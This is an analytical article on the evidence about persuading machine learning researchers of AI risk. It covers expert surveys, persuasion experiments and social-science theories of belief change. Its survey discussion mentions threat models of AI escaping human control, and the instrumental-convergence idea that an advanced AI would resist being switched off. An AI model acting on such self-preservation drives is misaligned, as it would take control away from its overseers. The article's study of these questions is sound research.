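# What evidence says about persuading machine learning researchers of AI risk

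## What it means to persuade a machine learning researcher of AI risk

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence uses it. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who work on machine learning disagree widely about how seriously to take this risk, and some who take it very seriously have tried to persuade the others through talks, reading lists, long interviews, open letters and debates. Social scientists have studied persuasion for decades on subjects such as climate change, but only a handful of studies deal with machine learning researchers, and most of those are small.

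A machine learning researcher is someone who publishes or works professionally on machine learning, whether or not on safety. This includes professors, doctoral students who have published, and engineers at technology companies, who have different kinds of influence. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics, companies produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and universities produced one. But academics wrote 68% of the AI papers of 2024, while company staff wrote 11.5%.

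The people who build the most powerful AI systems are mostly not the people who write the papers, so a study that recruits from conference author lists will mostly reach academics. Severin Field recruited this way for a survey of 111 AI experts, and about two thirds of the respondents were academics, while 16% were from industry. Academics still matter because they teach the engineers whom companies later hire, choose which problems get studied, and advise governments. Their public statements also carry weight. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

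### Four claims

"Persuading someone of AI risk" can mean winning agreement to any of four claims:

- The capability claim: AI that outdoes people at most intellectual work is coming, soon enough to plan for.
- The goals claim: such AI may pursue goals that its makers did not intend.
- The catastrophe claim: the result could be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control.
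- The action claim: someone, perhaps the researcher in question, should do something about it now.

A researcher who accepts one claim about AI risk may not accept the next. One may expect machines to overtake human scientists within ten years but also expect people to keep control of them, because engineers will test the systems and switch off the bad ones. Another may find the argument about unintended goals sound but think it has no practical importance, because they see nothing in present methods that leads to the kind of machine it describes.

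A large change in a researcher's view of one claim can have little effect on their overall estimate of AI risk. Suppose a researcher gives the capability claim a probability of 50%, the goals claim 20% if the capability arrives, and catastrophe 20% if both hold. The chance of catastrophe by this route is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. If a talk on the pace of progress persuades them to raise the first probability to 90%, the chance of catastrophe rises only to 3.6%.

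The claims also do not form a single chain. People could cause a catastrophe by misusing an obedient system that has no unintended goals, and one of Field's respondents thought the real danger was slow harm to society, from false news and inequality to autonomous weapons. The action claim is of a different type because it depends on what action would require and whether it would help. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% can therefore think that nothing useful is possible yet, while someone who puts it at 1% can favour a large research effort to prevent it.

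In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least about a fifth of the sample must therefore have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since someone can think that talk about AI risk is exaggerated and still want specialists to keep an eye on it. Whether a campaigner counted these people as persuaded or sceptical would depend on which of the two answers the campaigner heard.

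### Four outcomes

Researchers who study persuasion also have to decide what counts as success. They can measure whether people pay attention to a message and believe its claim, how much priority they give the matter, and what they do.

Attention is the least demanding form of persuasion. It covers accepting an invitation, finishing a text, or wanting to hear more, and it can fail before the person has considered any argument. Of Field's 111 participants, 87 continued past a short reading to the last part of the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a good example of measuring belief and priority, using a questionnaire given to the audience of a talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin is a physicist there. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that warns against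 building superhuman AI. Respondents gave their probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, their confidence in that number, and their level of agreement with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about global priorities. The questionnaire did not measure action.

Vael Gates interviewed machine learning researchers about AI risk in 2022 and emailed them two yes-or-no questions five to six months later. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, an analysis of those interviews, one question was whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and the other was whether it caused them to take any new actions in their work. Interviewees could answer yes to the first without having done anything differently. A yes to the second is still self-reported, and the action could be anything from mentioning AI risk to a colleague to changing fields.

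The best evidence that these outcomes don't always change together is from climate research. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-screening task in which each completed page paid for a real tree. Making climate change feel closer raised belief most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support most (2.6 points), and material that stirred negative emotions raised willingness to share most (12.1%). None of the 11 increased the number of trees planted, and several reduced it.

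People can also act on AI without believing that it could cause human extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 members of the public. Existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people, and the effects of AI on jobs and children were the strongest. Someone who joins a campaign over jobs may still think the idea of extinction from AI is absurd. We don't know whether machine learning researchers would respond to these themes in the same way.

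### Three ways for a message to fail

A message backfires when it leaves people's beliefs further from its claim than they would have been without the message. People often say that any message that doesn't work "backfired", but having no effect is different from backfiring, and being disliked is different from both.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested whether parents would respond to an AI-written letter from a person or child of the future. In this randomised test of 1,654 people, neither letter produced a statistically significant rise or fall in support for climate policy or willingness to donate to a reforestation charity. Because the comparison group read a fact-based climate report, this result shows that the letters did no better than the facts, but leaves open whether both did some good. Field also found no significant shift from any of four readings, but only about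 22 of the 87 participants read each one, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Liking a text is different from being persuaded by it. A reader can find an essay shrill and still think its author has a point, or enjoy it without changing their mind. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, a small pilot in which researchers rated readings on AI risk, ran into this problem. One commenter suggested asking the researchers how much each text had changed their mind instead of whether they agreed with it, and suspected that the readings they liked were the ones that barely touched the central worry. If so, choosing texts by their ratings would favor polite ones that leave out that worry.

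True backfire seems to be uncommon. *Does the "backfire effect" exist*, a review of research on corrections by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, concludes that the effect is rare. But in the climate experiment, the negative-emotion material lowered policy support among people who began with low to moderate belief in climate change. The drop in tree planting is less clear evidence of backfire, because the exercises that reduced it were also the longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, five of the others showed a positive effect. Participants may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience rather than because their beliefs changed.

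A specialist who reads a poor argument for AI risk may reasonably conclude that the case is weaker than they had thought and lower their estimate of the risk. This counts as backfire under the definition, but a careful reader should respond this way if the argument was presented as the best available.

Why a message succeeds or fails is a separate question. The cause may be missing information (the deficit model), trust in the speaker (source credibility) or the wish to stay in good standing with one's group (identity-protective cognition).

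### How to read a persuasion study

At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares asked the audience the same questions before and after the event, and matched the answers of 89 people. Afterwards, 29 gave a higher probability of catastrophe, 6 gave a lower one, and the rest did not change their answer. The average rose by about 6 points. This shows that answers changed during the evening, but it is harder to say why. The hour included a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Some people might also have answered differently the second time merely because they had thought about the question.

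A control group deals with that problem. Its members answer the same questions but do not get the message being tested, and they are chosen at random so that the groups start out alike. Field's control group read a WIRED news story on blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention existential risk, while others read a warning such as an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If both groups had grown equally worried, Field could not have credited the warnings. The Harvard event had no control group.

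Participants may also show a demand effect, giving the answer they think the people running the study want. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour can guess what answers he hopes to see on his questionnaire. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt social pressure, which anonymous polling reduces but does not remove. The pressure is weaker in Gates's email follow-up months later, but it remains because the interviewees were replying to the interviewer.

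Self-selection distorts results when the people who take part differ from those who don't. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median answer before the talk was already between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% in a large survey of AI researchers. Only 8 of the 89 respondents were faculty or academic researchers, so we can learn little from the figures about machine learning researchers. People dropping out could also have skewed the results. About 180 people came, and 40 of them filled in the first questionnaire but not the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the average would have risen even if nobody changed their mind.

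A low response rate is a warning sign for the same distortion, although even a tenth of the people invited would represent the whole group well enough if they replied purely by chance. Field emailed 1,090 people and heard from roughly 10%. The results are distorted when the decision to reply depends on the opinion under study, and there is at least one named example of this. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to take part in a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions, thought many of them took the existential-risk point of view for granted, and declined. His refusal proves nothing about the other non-respondents, but it shows how a survey can lose sceptics in particular.

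### Persuasion and truth

These precautions don't test whether the message is true. A well-run experiment can show that a talk changes minds even if the talk is wrong. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift in their audience's questionnaire answers. This ratio compares the hypothesis that people were as likely to move down as up with the hypothesis that upward moves were as common as they turned out to be. It is evidence that the audience moved, but it has no bearing on the probability of catastrophe.

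They also take people's increased confidence as a sign that these were real belief updates. That may be so, but a rousing one-sided case would also make newcomers more confident, and newcomers moved the most in their data.

Updating, strictly speaking, means revising a probability by an amount that depends on the new evidence. A researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% gives it odds of 1 to 19. If a new experimental result is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, the odds should double to 2 to 19, or a little under 10%. If the result is equally likely either way, the estimate should not change, however vivid the presentation.

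Some methods persuade people of more than the evidence supports. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the same techniques that made AI systems more persuasive made them less accurate. A campaigner who judged methods only by how many minds they changed would choose those techniques.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, classifies doubts about AI risk, compares them with other kinds of scientific scepticism, and suggests ways to reduce them among AI researchers. The comparison assumes that the doubters are wrong, which is the point in dispute. Field also draws a parallel with climate scepticism, but acknowledges that undue alarm would also do damage.

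A good method of persuasion changes people's minds when, and only when, the evidence is good. Testing for this requires trying the method on bad arguments as well as good ones. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal test by AI Impacts on members of the American public, partly did this by including a control argument among the serious ones. Readers' average ratings of how compelling the arguments were all fell between 2 and 3, including the rating for the control. Changes in readers' probabilities separated the arguments better, with those the testers thought weakest, including the control, doing roughly worst.

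## Surveys: what machine learning researchers believe about AI risk

The best-known evidence on what machine learning researchers believe about AI risk is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had published the year before in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey team offered $50 for taking part and said little about the subject in the invitation, so as not to attract people with strong views. About 15% of those invited replied.

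The team asked 1,321 of the participants for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Many participants answered close to zero, but high answers from others pulled the mean up. About a quarter gave 19% or more.

A campaigner can therefore correctly say that AI researchers put the risk at 16% on average, although at least half of them said 5% or less. The gap between the mean and the median also matters for measuring persuasion. If the person at 60% in the example moved to 90%, the mean would rise by 6 points and the median would not change.

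The median answer was 5% among both academics and industry researchers. This makes it less concerning that surveys of conference authors mostly reach academics, though company researchers who publish may think differently from colleagues who don't.

### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the extinction question and gave each to a different random group. They also asked nearly all respondents about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

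| What participants estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

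Participants asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about extinction from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely. Each person saw only one version of the question, but random groups of this size should hold much the same views. The wording probably caused the difference, since a specific route to disaster is easier to picture than disaster in general, and people tend to judge what they can picture as more probable.

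The answers about high-level machine intelligence were odd in the opposite way. Participants had to assume that such machines will exist, and the worst category covered anything as bad as extinction, so the answers should have been at least as high as those to the general extinction question. Instead, the mean was lower, at 9%. The two means would be consistent only if AI that never reached this level were more dangerous than AI that did. The format may explain the difference, since participants had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which left less for each.

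Forecasts of timing were even more sensitive to how the question was asked. Participants gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance to machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. The date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance was 17 years away when the survey named probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when it named years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of some rare events. They think expertise and quantitative training may protect AI researchers from an effect of that size, but don't claim that researchers are immune to such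 effects.

A single number from a survey like this is a poor baseline for a persuasion study, unless the study repeats the question word for word. The 6-point rise after the Harvard talk is smaller than the 10-point spread between the highest and lowest means in the table. Under every wording, though, many researchers took the danger seriously, with between 38% and 51% giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

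On the question about high-level machine intelligence, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more. Campaigners will therefore often be wrong if they assume that an optimistic researcher needs persuading of AI risk.

### Whether views have moved

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction all came out in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Median estimates of catastrophe did not change, staying at 5% both for extremely bad outcomes and on the general extinction question. The mean fell from 14% to 9% for extremely bad outcomes and went from 15.7% to 16.2% on the extinction question.

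The survey answers don't quite show that progress in AI convinces researchers of the capability claim without changing their views on the catastrophe claim. One question told participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence arrives, and the extinction questions that the team asked in both years had no deadline. A researcher who expects a 5% chance of disaster whenever the machines arrive has no reason to change that answer on hearing that they will arrive sooner, unless less time to prepare makes disaster more likely. Answers to the version limited to the next 100 years would reflect a change in expected timing, but the team first used that version in 2023.

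The two surveys also questioned different people. The 2022 survey recruited from two conferences instead of six venues, and only 149 researchers answered its general extinction question. Grace and colleagues checked whether the choice of venues mattered and found that researchers from the original two conferences held much the same opinions as the rest. Even so, if a year of rapid progress and prominent warnings had greatly alarmed the field, the figures should have shown some sign of it.

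The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) covers answers from the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts had announced no newer edition of the survey by early January 2026.

A panel gives better evidence of change because the same people answer again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In this round, the Institute for the first time repeated a question from the panel's first round in summer 2025. It also asked when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. We can't read these dates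 as a change from the Expert Survey's 2047 because the milestones are different.

Experts on the panel have also underestimated near-term AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed. Researchers can revise their forecasts in response to this kind of evidence about capability without a campaigner persuading them.

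### Letting researchers name their own worries

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London criticise the Expert Survey for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction. They argue that this treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and gives them no chance to describe the risks in their own terms. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey concentrates on existential risk.

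Their own survey ran in the summer of 2024. They emailed 99,516 AI preprint authors, had a response rate of 7.6%, and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, less than hype about AI (5.1%).

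The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew the categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives about 10%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into more than one category. Some of these answers were also about lesser dangers. The team's example for alignment and control is a worry about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it serves our interests. On the other hand, some answers about malicious use could have been about catastrophes. The share whose greatest worry was some kind of catastrophe is therefore uncertain, but it was clearly a minority.

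Asking what worries people most is also different from asking how likely an outcome is. Someone can put extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. Participants in the Expert Survey seemed to think this way when asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The two surveys therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest.

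In October 2025 Katja Grace published answers to questions about the Expert Survey's methods on the AI Impacts blog. The original paper already answers part of the criticism. In it, Grace and colleagues write that researchers' predictions are one useful piece of evidence, not a reliable guide to the truth. Asking for probabilities did not hide uncertainty, since 64% of participants gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The UCL team has a stronger point when it says that a question about extinction brings up a subject participants might not have raised themselves, since few did raise it when given an empty text box.

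In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, O'Donovan and colleagues say they value the answers as evidence of how researchers currently perceive risk, not as predictions. That is a good reason to ask an open question, but it limits what can be concluded from the answers. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different machines in mind.

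The open answers suggest that most researchers will already have a danger other than extinction in mind when someone tries to persuade them, and that some will hear talk of extinction as an example of the hype that worries them.

### Safety research and the speed of progress

On the action claim, 70% of those asked in the 2023 Expert Survey thought that society should give AI safety research more priority. The survey also presented Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. In response, 54% said this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other AI problems. But participants did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

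Researchers are split on how fast AI should develop. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the UCL survey, four in ten respondents said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. In Field's survey, 51% wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never.

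*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, a news report by Sandle (2026), describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Opinion may have hardened since 2023. The result may also reflect the question's wording, since someone can want the few most powerful projects to slow down and be happy for the rest of the field to speed up. Distinguishing these explanations would require answers to the same question from similar researchers in both years.

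In the UCL survey, respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), but they were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Convincing a researcher that AGI is coming may therefore lead them to support faster development.

### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

Field tried to find the reasons for such differences. Most respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but this doesn't show much about how they picture the danger. So Field also asked whether they agreed with statements about what advanced AI will be like, and found that their beliefs tended to cluster into two groups.

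In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should be concerned. People who wanted AGI soon rated their agreement that we can always turn AIs off at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI.

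Field writes that experts cluster into these two viewpoints. The evidence is a network of correlations between statements, which shows that certain answers tend to go together but not that researchers divide into two camps. The correlations are also fairly weak. For example, agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about has a correlation of 0.33 with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, so either answer accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must hold a mixture of the two views, and a campaigner who sorts researchers into camps will misjudge those respondents.

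Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that an advanced AI would pursue some of the same sub-goals whatever its final goal was. The usual example is staying switched on, because a machine that is off can't achieve anything. According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The detailed results also show that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% knew a little.

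Respondents who knew the safety terms were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field infers that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If this explanation, known as the deficit model, were right, the obvious remedy would be to explain the concepts.

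The correlations are too weak to support that conclusion. The strongest, between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and believing that we can always turn AIs off, is −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Familiarity with the terms had almost no relation to agreement that researchers should be concerned, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.09. If ignorance kept researchers from being concerned, those who knew the terms should have been noticeably more likely to agree.

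Causation could also run the other way, with people who worry about AI going on to read about it and learn the vocabulary. Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought a lot about AI risk gave a median extinction probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it, but they warn that worry may have led people to think more about the subject.

Career choice could explain both knowledge of AI safety terms and concern about AI risk. About 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. They know the terms because of their job, and many probably chose the job because they were already worried. On average, they rated their agreement that we can always turn AIs off at 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 among academics.

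Suppose these few specialists' knowledge of "instrumental convergence" was 1.3 standard deviations above the average for the whole sample, which seems plausible. By a rough calculation, their answers alone would then produce a correlation of about −0.14 between knowing the term and believing in the off switch, even if the two were unrelated among everyone else. That is nearly half the correlation Field found.

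Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, so at least some accepted the idea without knowing the term.

Field's most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning and engineering concepts than the others did. Sceptics could use the same reasoning to argue that concern about AI comes from not understanding machine learning, but that inference is as unfounded as the opposite one. Only a randomised test, like Field's small one with the readings, can show whether knowledge changes beliefs.

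### What researchers think about each other

Second-order beliefs are beliefs about what one's colleagues believe. They could affect persuasion because a researcher who expects colleagues to scoff may keep quiet about a worry that many of them share.

The 2023 Expert Survey has a little evidence on whether AI researchers know what their colleagues believe. Grace and colleagues asked 671 participants how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence will exist. Some 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". But participants did not have to guess the typical researcher's date, so we can't tell how many were right about their colleagues. For views on extinction, a better test would be to ask researchers what share of the field they think gives it at least a 10% chance, and compare their guesses with the real figure.

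The same participants rated how much people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Grace and colleagues suggest these participants may have been thinking of the general public. Among UCL respondents, 5.4% named the public's poor understanding of AI as their greatest worry, and industry researchers were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much.

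Between 41% and 51% of participants in the Expert Survey gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. But a privately worried researcher who hears colleagues attribute concern about AI to ignorance may not know they mean the public, and could easily conclude that few experts are worried.

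## Theory: why evidence, trust and group loyalty should matter

Surveys can show how many machine learning researchers worry about AI risk, but not what would make the others reconsider. Social scientists have theories about how missing information, distrust and group loyalty affect people's beliefs. They developed these theories mostly with students and the general public in mind, and the theories lead to different expectations about experts.

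### Missing information

The deficit model is the idea that people reject a scientific claim because they lack information, and that supplying it will change their minds. *Digging for the roots of the deficit model* (Nerlich, 2017) traces the name to a 1988 draft workshop paper by Brian Wynne, a British scholar of science and society who criticized the idea. Critics often blame the idea on a 1985 report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, but Nerlich found little sign of it there. The report argued that understanding science would improve public decisions, though not because people would then make the "right" ones. Nerlich also looked for the original evidence that scientists held the view Wynne attributed to them but couldn't find any, though later studies do seem to show that some scientists hold it.

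Early surveys only weakly supported the model. Ziman (1991), in *Public Understanding of Science*, reported that British adults who knew more about science generally viewed it more favorably, but that the link was weak. Those who knew more were more supportive of obviously useful work, such as better computers, but more opposed to morally contentious work, such as research on human embryos. A machine learning researcher who studies the arguments for AI risk might likewise accept some of them and reject others more firmly than before.

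*The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) suggests several reasons why the deficit model has survived decades of criticism. Scientists learn to change their minds when the data require it, and assume that other people do the same. Few science degrees teach communication. Many scientists also see the public as outsiders, and policymakers like a problem that more education can solve. The survey evidence behind this is thin. At one American university, scientists who thought better of the social sciences were less likely to apply the deficit model to opinions about nanotechnology. But the result met only a loose standard of statistical significance, and all the factors in the analysis together explained 6.9% of the variation.

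Simis and colleagues also write that knowledge often matters, though trust and existing values often matter more. One of them, Sara Yeo, has since defended part of the deficit model. Besley and Yeo (2026), in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is*, argue that the evidence against the model shows only that textbook knowledge is weakly related to favourable attitudes to science. Information about risks and benefits, or about what other people do, can affect beliefs even when communication is one-way.

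That distinction matters for AI risk because machine learning researchers already have the textbook knowledge. They may lack a particular argument or experimental result, and Field's finding that most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence" suggests that some do. But the deficit model also assumes that the missing information supports the warning. A researcher who learns the argument and finds a flaw in it will be better informed but still not persuaded.

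### Who is speaking

Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. In the classic experiment, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four topics and varied only the name at the end. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated trustworthy. The students answered opinion questions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, giving 244 readings to analyse.

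Hovland and Weiss measured how often students' opinions moved towards an article's conclusion, minus how often they moved away. This net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones such as Pravda. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of the quiz questions correctly, so the gap came from how far they believed the source.

Four weeks later the gap had gone, because the net change had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss call the rise a "sleeper effect", and suggest that people stop connecting the content with its source before they forget the content. They didn't expect this to happen with speakers so closely identified with a position that the topic brings them to mind. Many prominent speakers on AI risk are identified with it that closely. Someone who hears Nate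 Soares talk about extinction will probably still connect the argument with him, and with any doubts they had about him, a month later.

The experiment had no neutral source, so it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name made an article more persuasive or Pravda's made it less so. It also didn't separate expertise from honesty. Pravda's editors might have known a lot about submarines but lied, while the film-gossip columnist Hovland and Weiss used for another topic might have been honest but ignorant.

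On AI risk, expertise and impartiality often don't go together. The head of an AI company has expert staff and a large financial interest, and a philosopher may have neither. Ziman reports that a source's credibility depends strongly on its perceived interests in the particular context, and people can read an AI company's interests in opposite ways. A company's warning may sound like advertising for a very powerful product, or like an admission that could bring regulation on the company. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) notes that listeners may believe a speaker who seems to argue against the speaker's own interests.

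### Two routes to persuasion

The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo wanted to explain why an expert speaker sometimes made a message more persuasive, sometimes made it less persuasive and sometimes made no difference. They proposed that people change their minds by two routes. On the central route, people think through the arguments and compare them with what they already know, which requires both motivation and ability. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue, such as the speaker's reputation or the number of arguments. Petty and Cacioppo compare people on the central route to students who have studied for a multiple-choice exam and work out each answer. Students who don't know the material, or don't care, may choose "b" because the last two answers were "c".

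Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 University of Missouri students. Each heard a recording in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some heard strong arguments, mainly statistics, and others heard weak ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The supposed author was either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school. Half the students believed the exam might start the next year, and half believed it might start in ten years.

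| Arguments and supposed author | Attitude if the exam might start next year | Attitude if it might start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, national commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, national commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak, high school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

The scores are standardised, and students who heard no recording averaged −0.18. On average across the rows, scores were 1.1 points higher for strong arguments than for weak ones when the exam was a year away, and 0.3 points higher when it was ten years away. Scores were 0.1 points higher for the commission than for the high school class when the exam was a year away, and 0.7 points higher when it was ten years away.

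The theory predicts that machine learning researchers will give more weight to arguments than to who makes them, because they can evaluate the arguments and the subject is their own work. But students in the ten-year condition, who thought the exam would never affect them, paid more attention to who had written the recording, even though they could follow it as well as the other students. Researchers who regard AI risk as a problem for a later generation may likewise judge it by who signs the open letters.

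People who care about an issue don't always weigh arguments about it fairly. Petty and Cacioppo expect them to be fair when they have little stake in which answer is right, like a couple comparing mortgages, and biased when one answer threatens them, like parents wondering whether their child is a delinquent. A researcher who has spent twenty years improving AI systems is closer to the parents' position when considering whether such systems could kill everyone. Someone who left a good job to work on preventing that outcome can also find it threatening to give up the idea.

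Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments because students in an earlier test had mostly favourable thoughts about them. A well-made false argument could pass the same test, so the experiment did not show that involved listeners recognise the truth.

In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) found that people who could easily recall relevant information judged an opposing message critically and changed their views little, while those who could not were more likely to adopt its position. Specialists should therefore be hard to persuade in general. When arguments do change their minds, Petty and Cacioppo expect the change to last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behaviour more than a change based on a speaker's reputation.

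### Group loyalty

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has a different explanation for why capable people resist evidence. *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, 2017) defines identity-protective cognition as the tendency to accept or dismiss evidence according to the prevailing beliefs in one's group.

The theory holds that a researcher can be better off sharing their colleagues' view of AI risk even if that view is wrong. If an academic who works on image recognition wrongly dismisses the risk, their mistake will hardly change the chance of a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would harm them whatever they believed. But if they accept the risk and say so in a department that thinks it is science fiction, they may lose a collaborator or support on a hiring committee. Those losses would come soon and fall on them personally.

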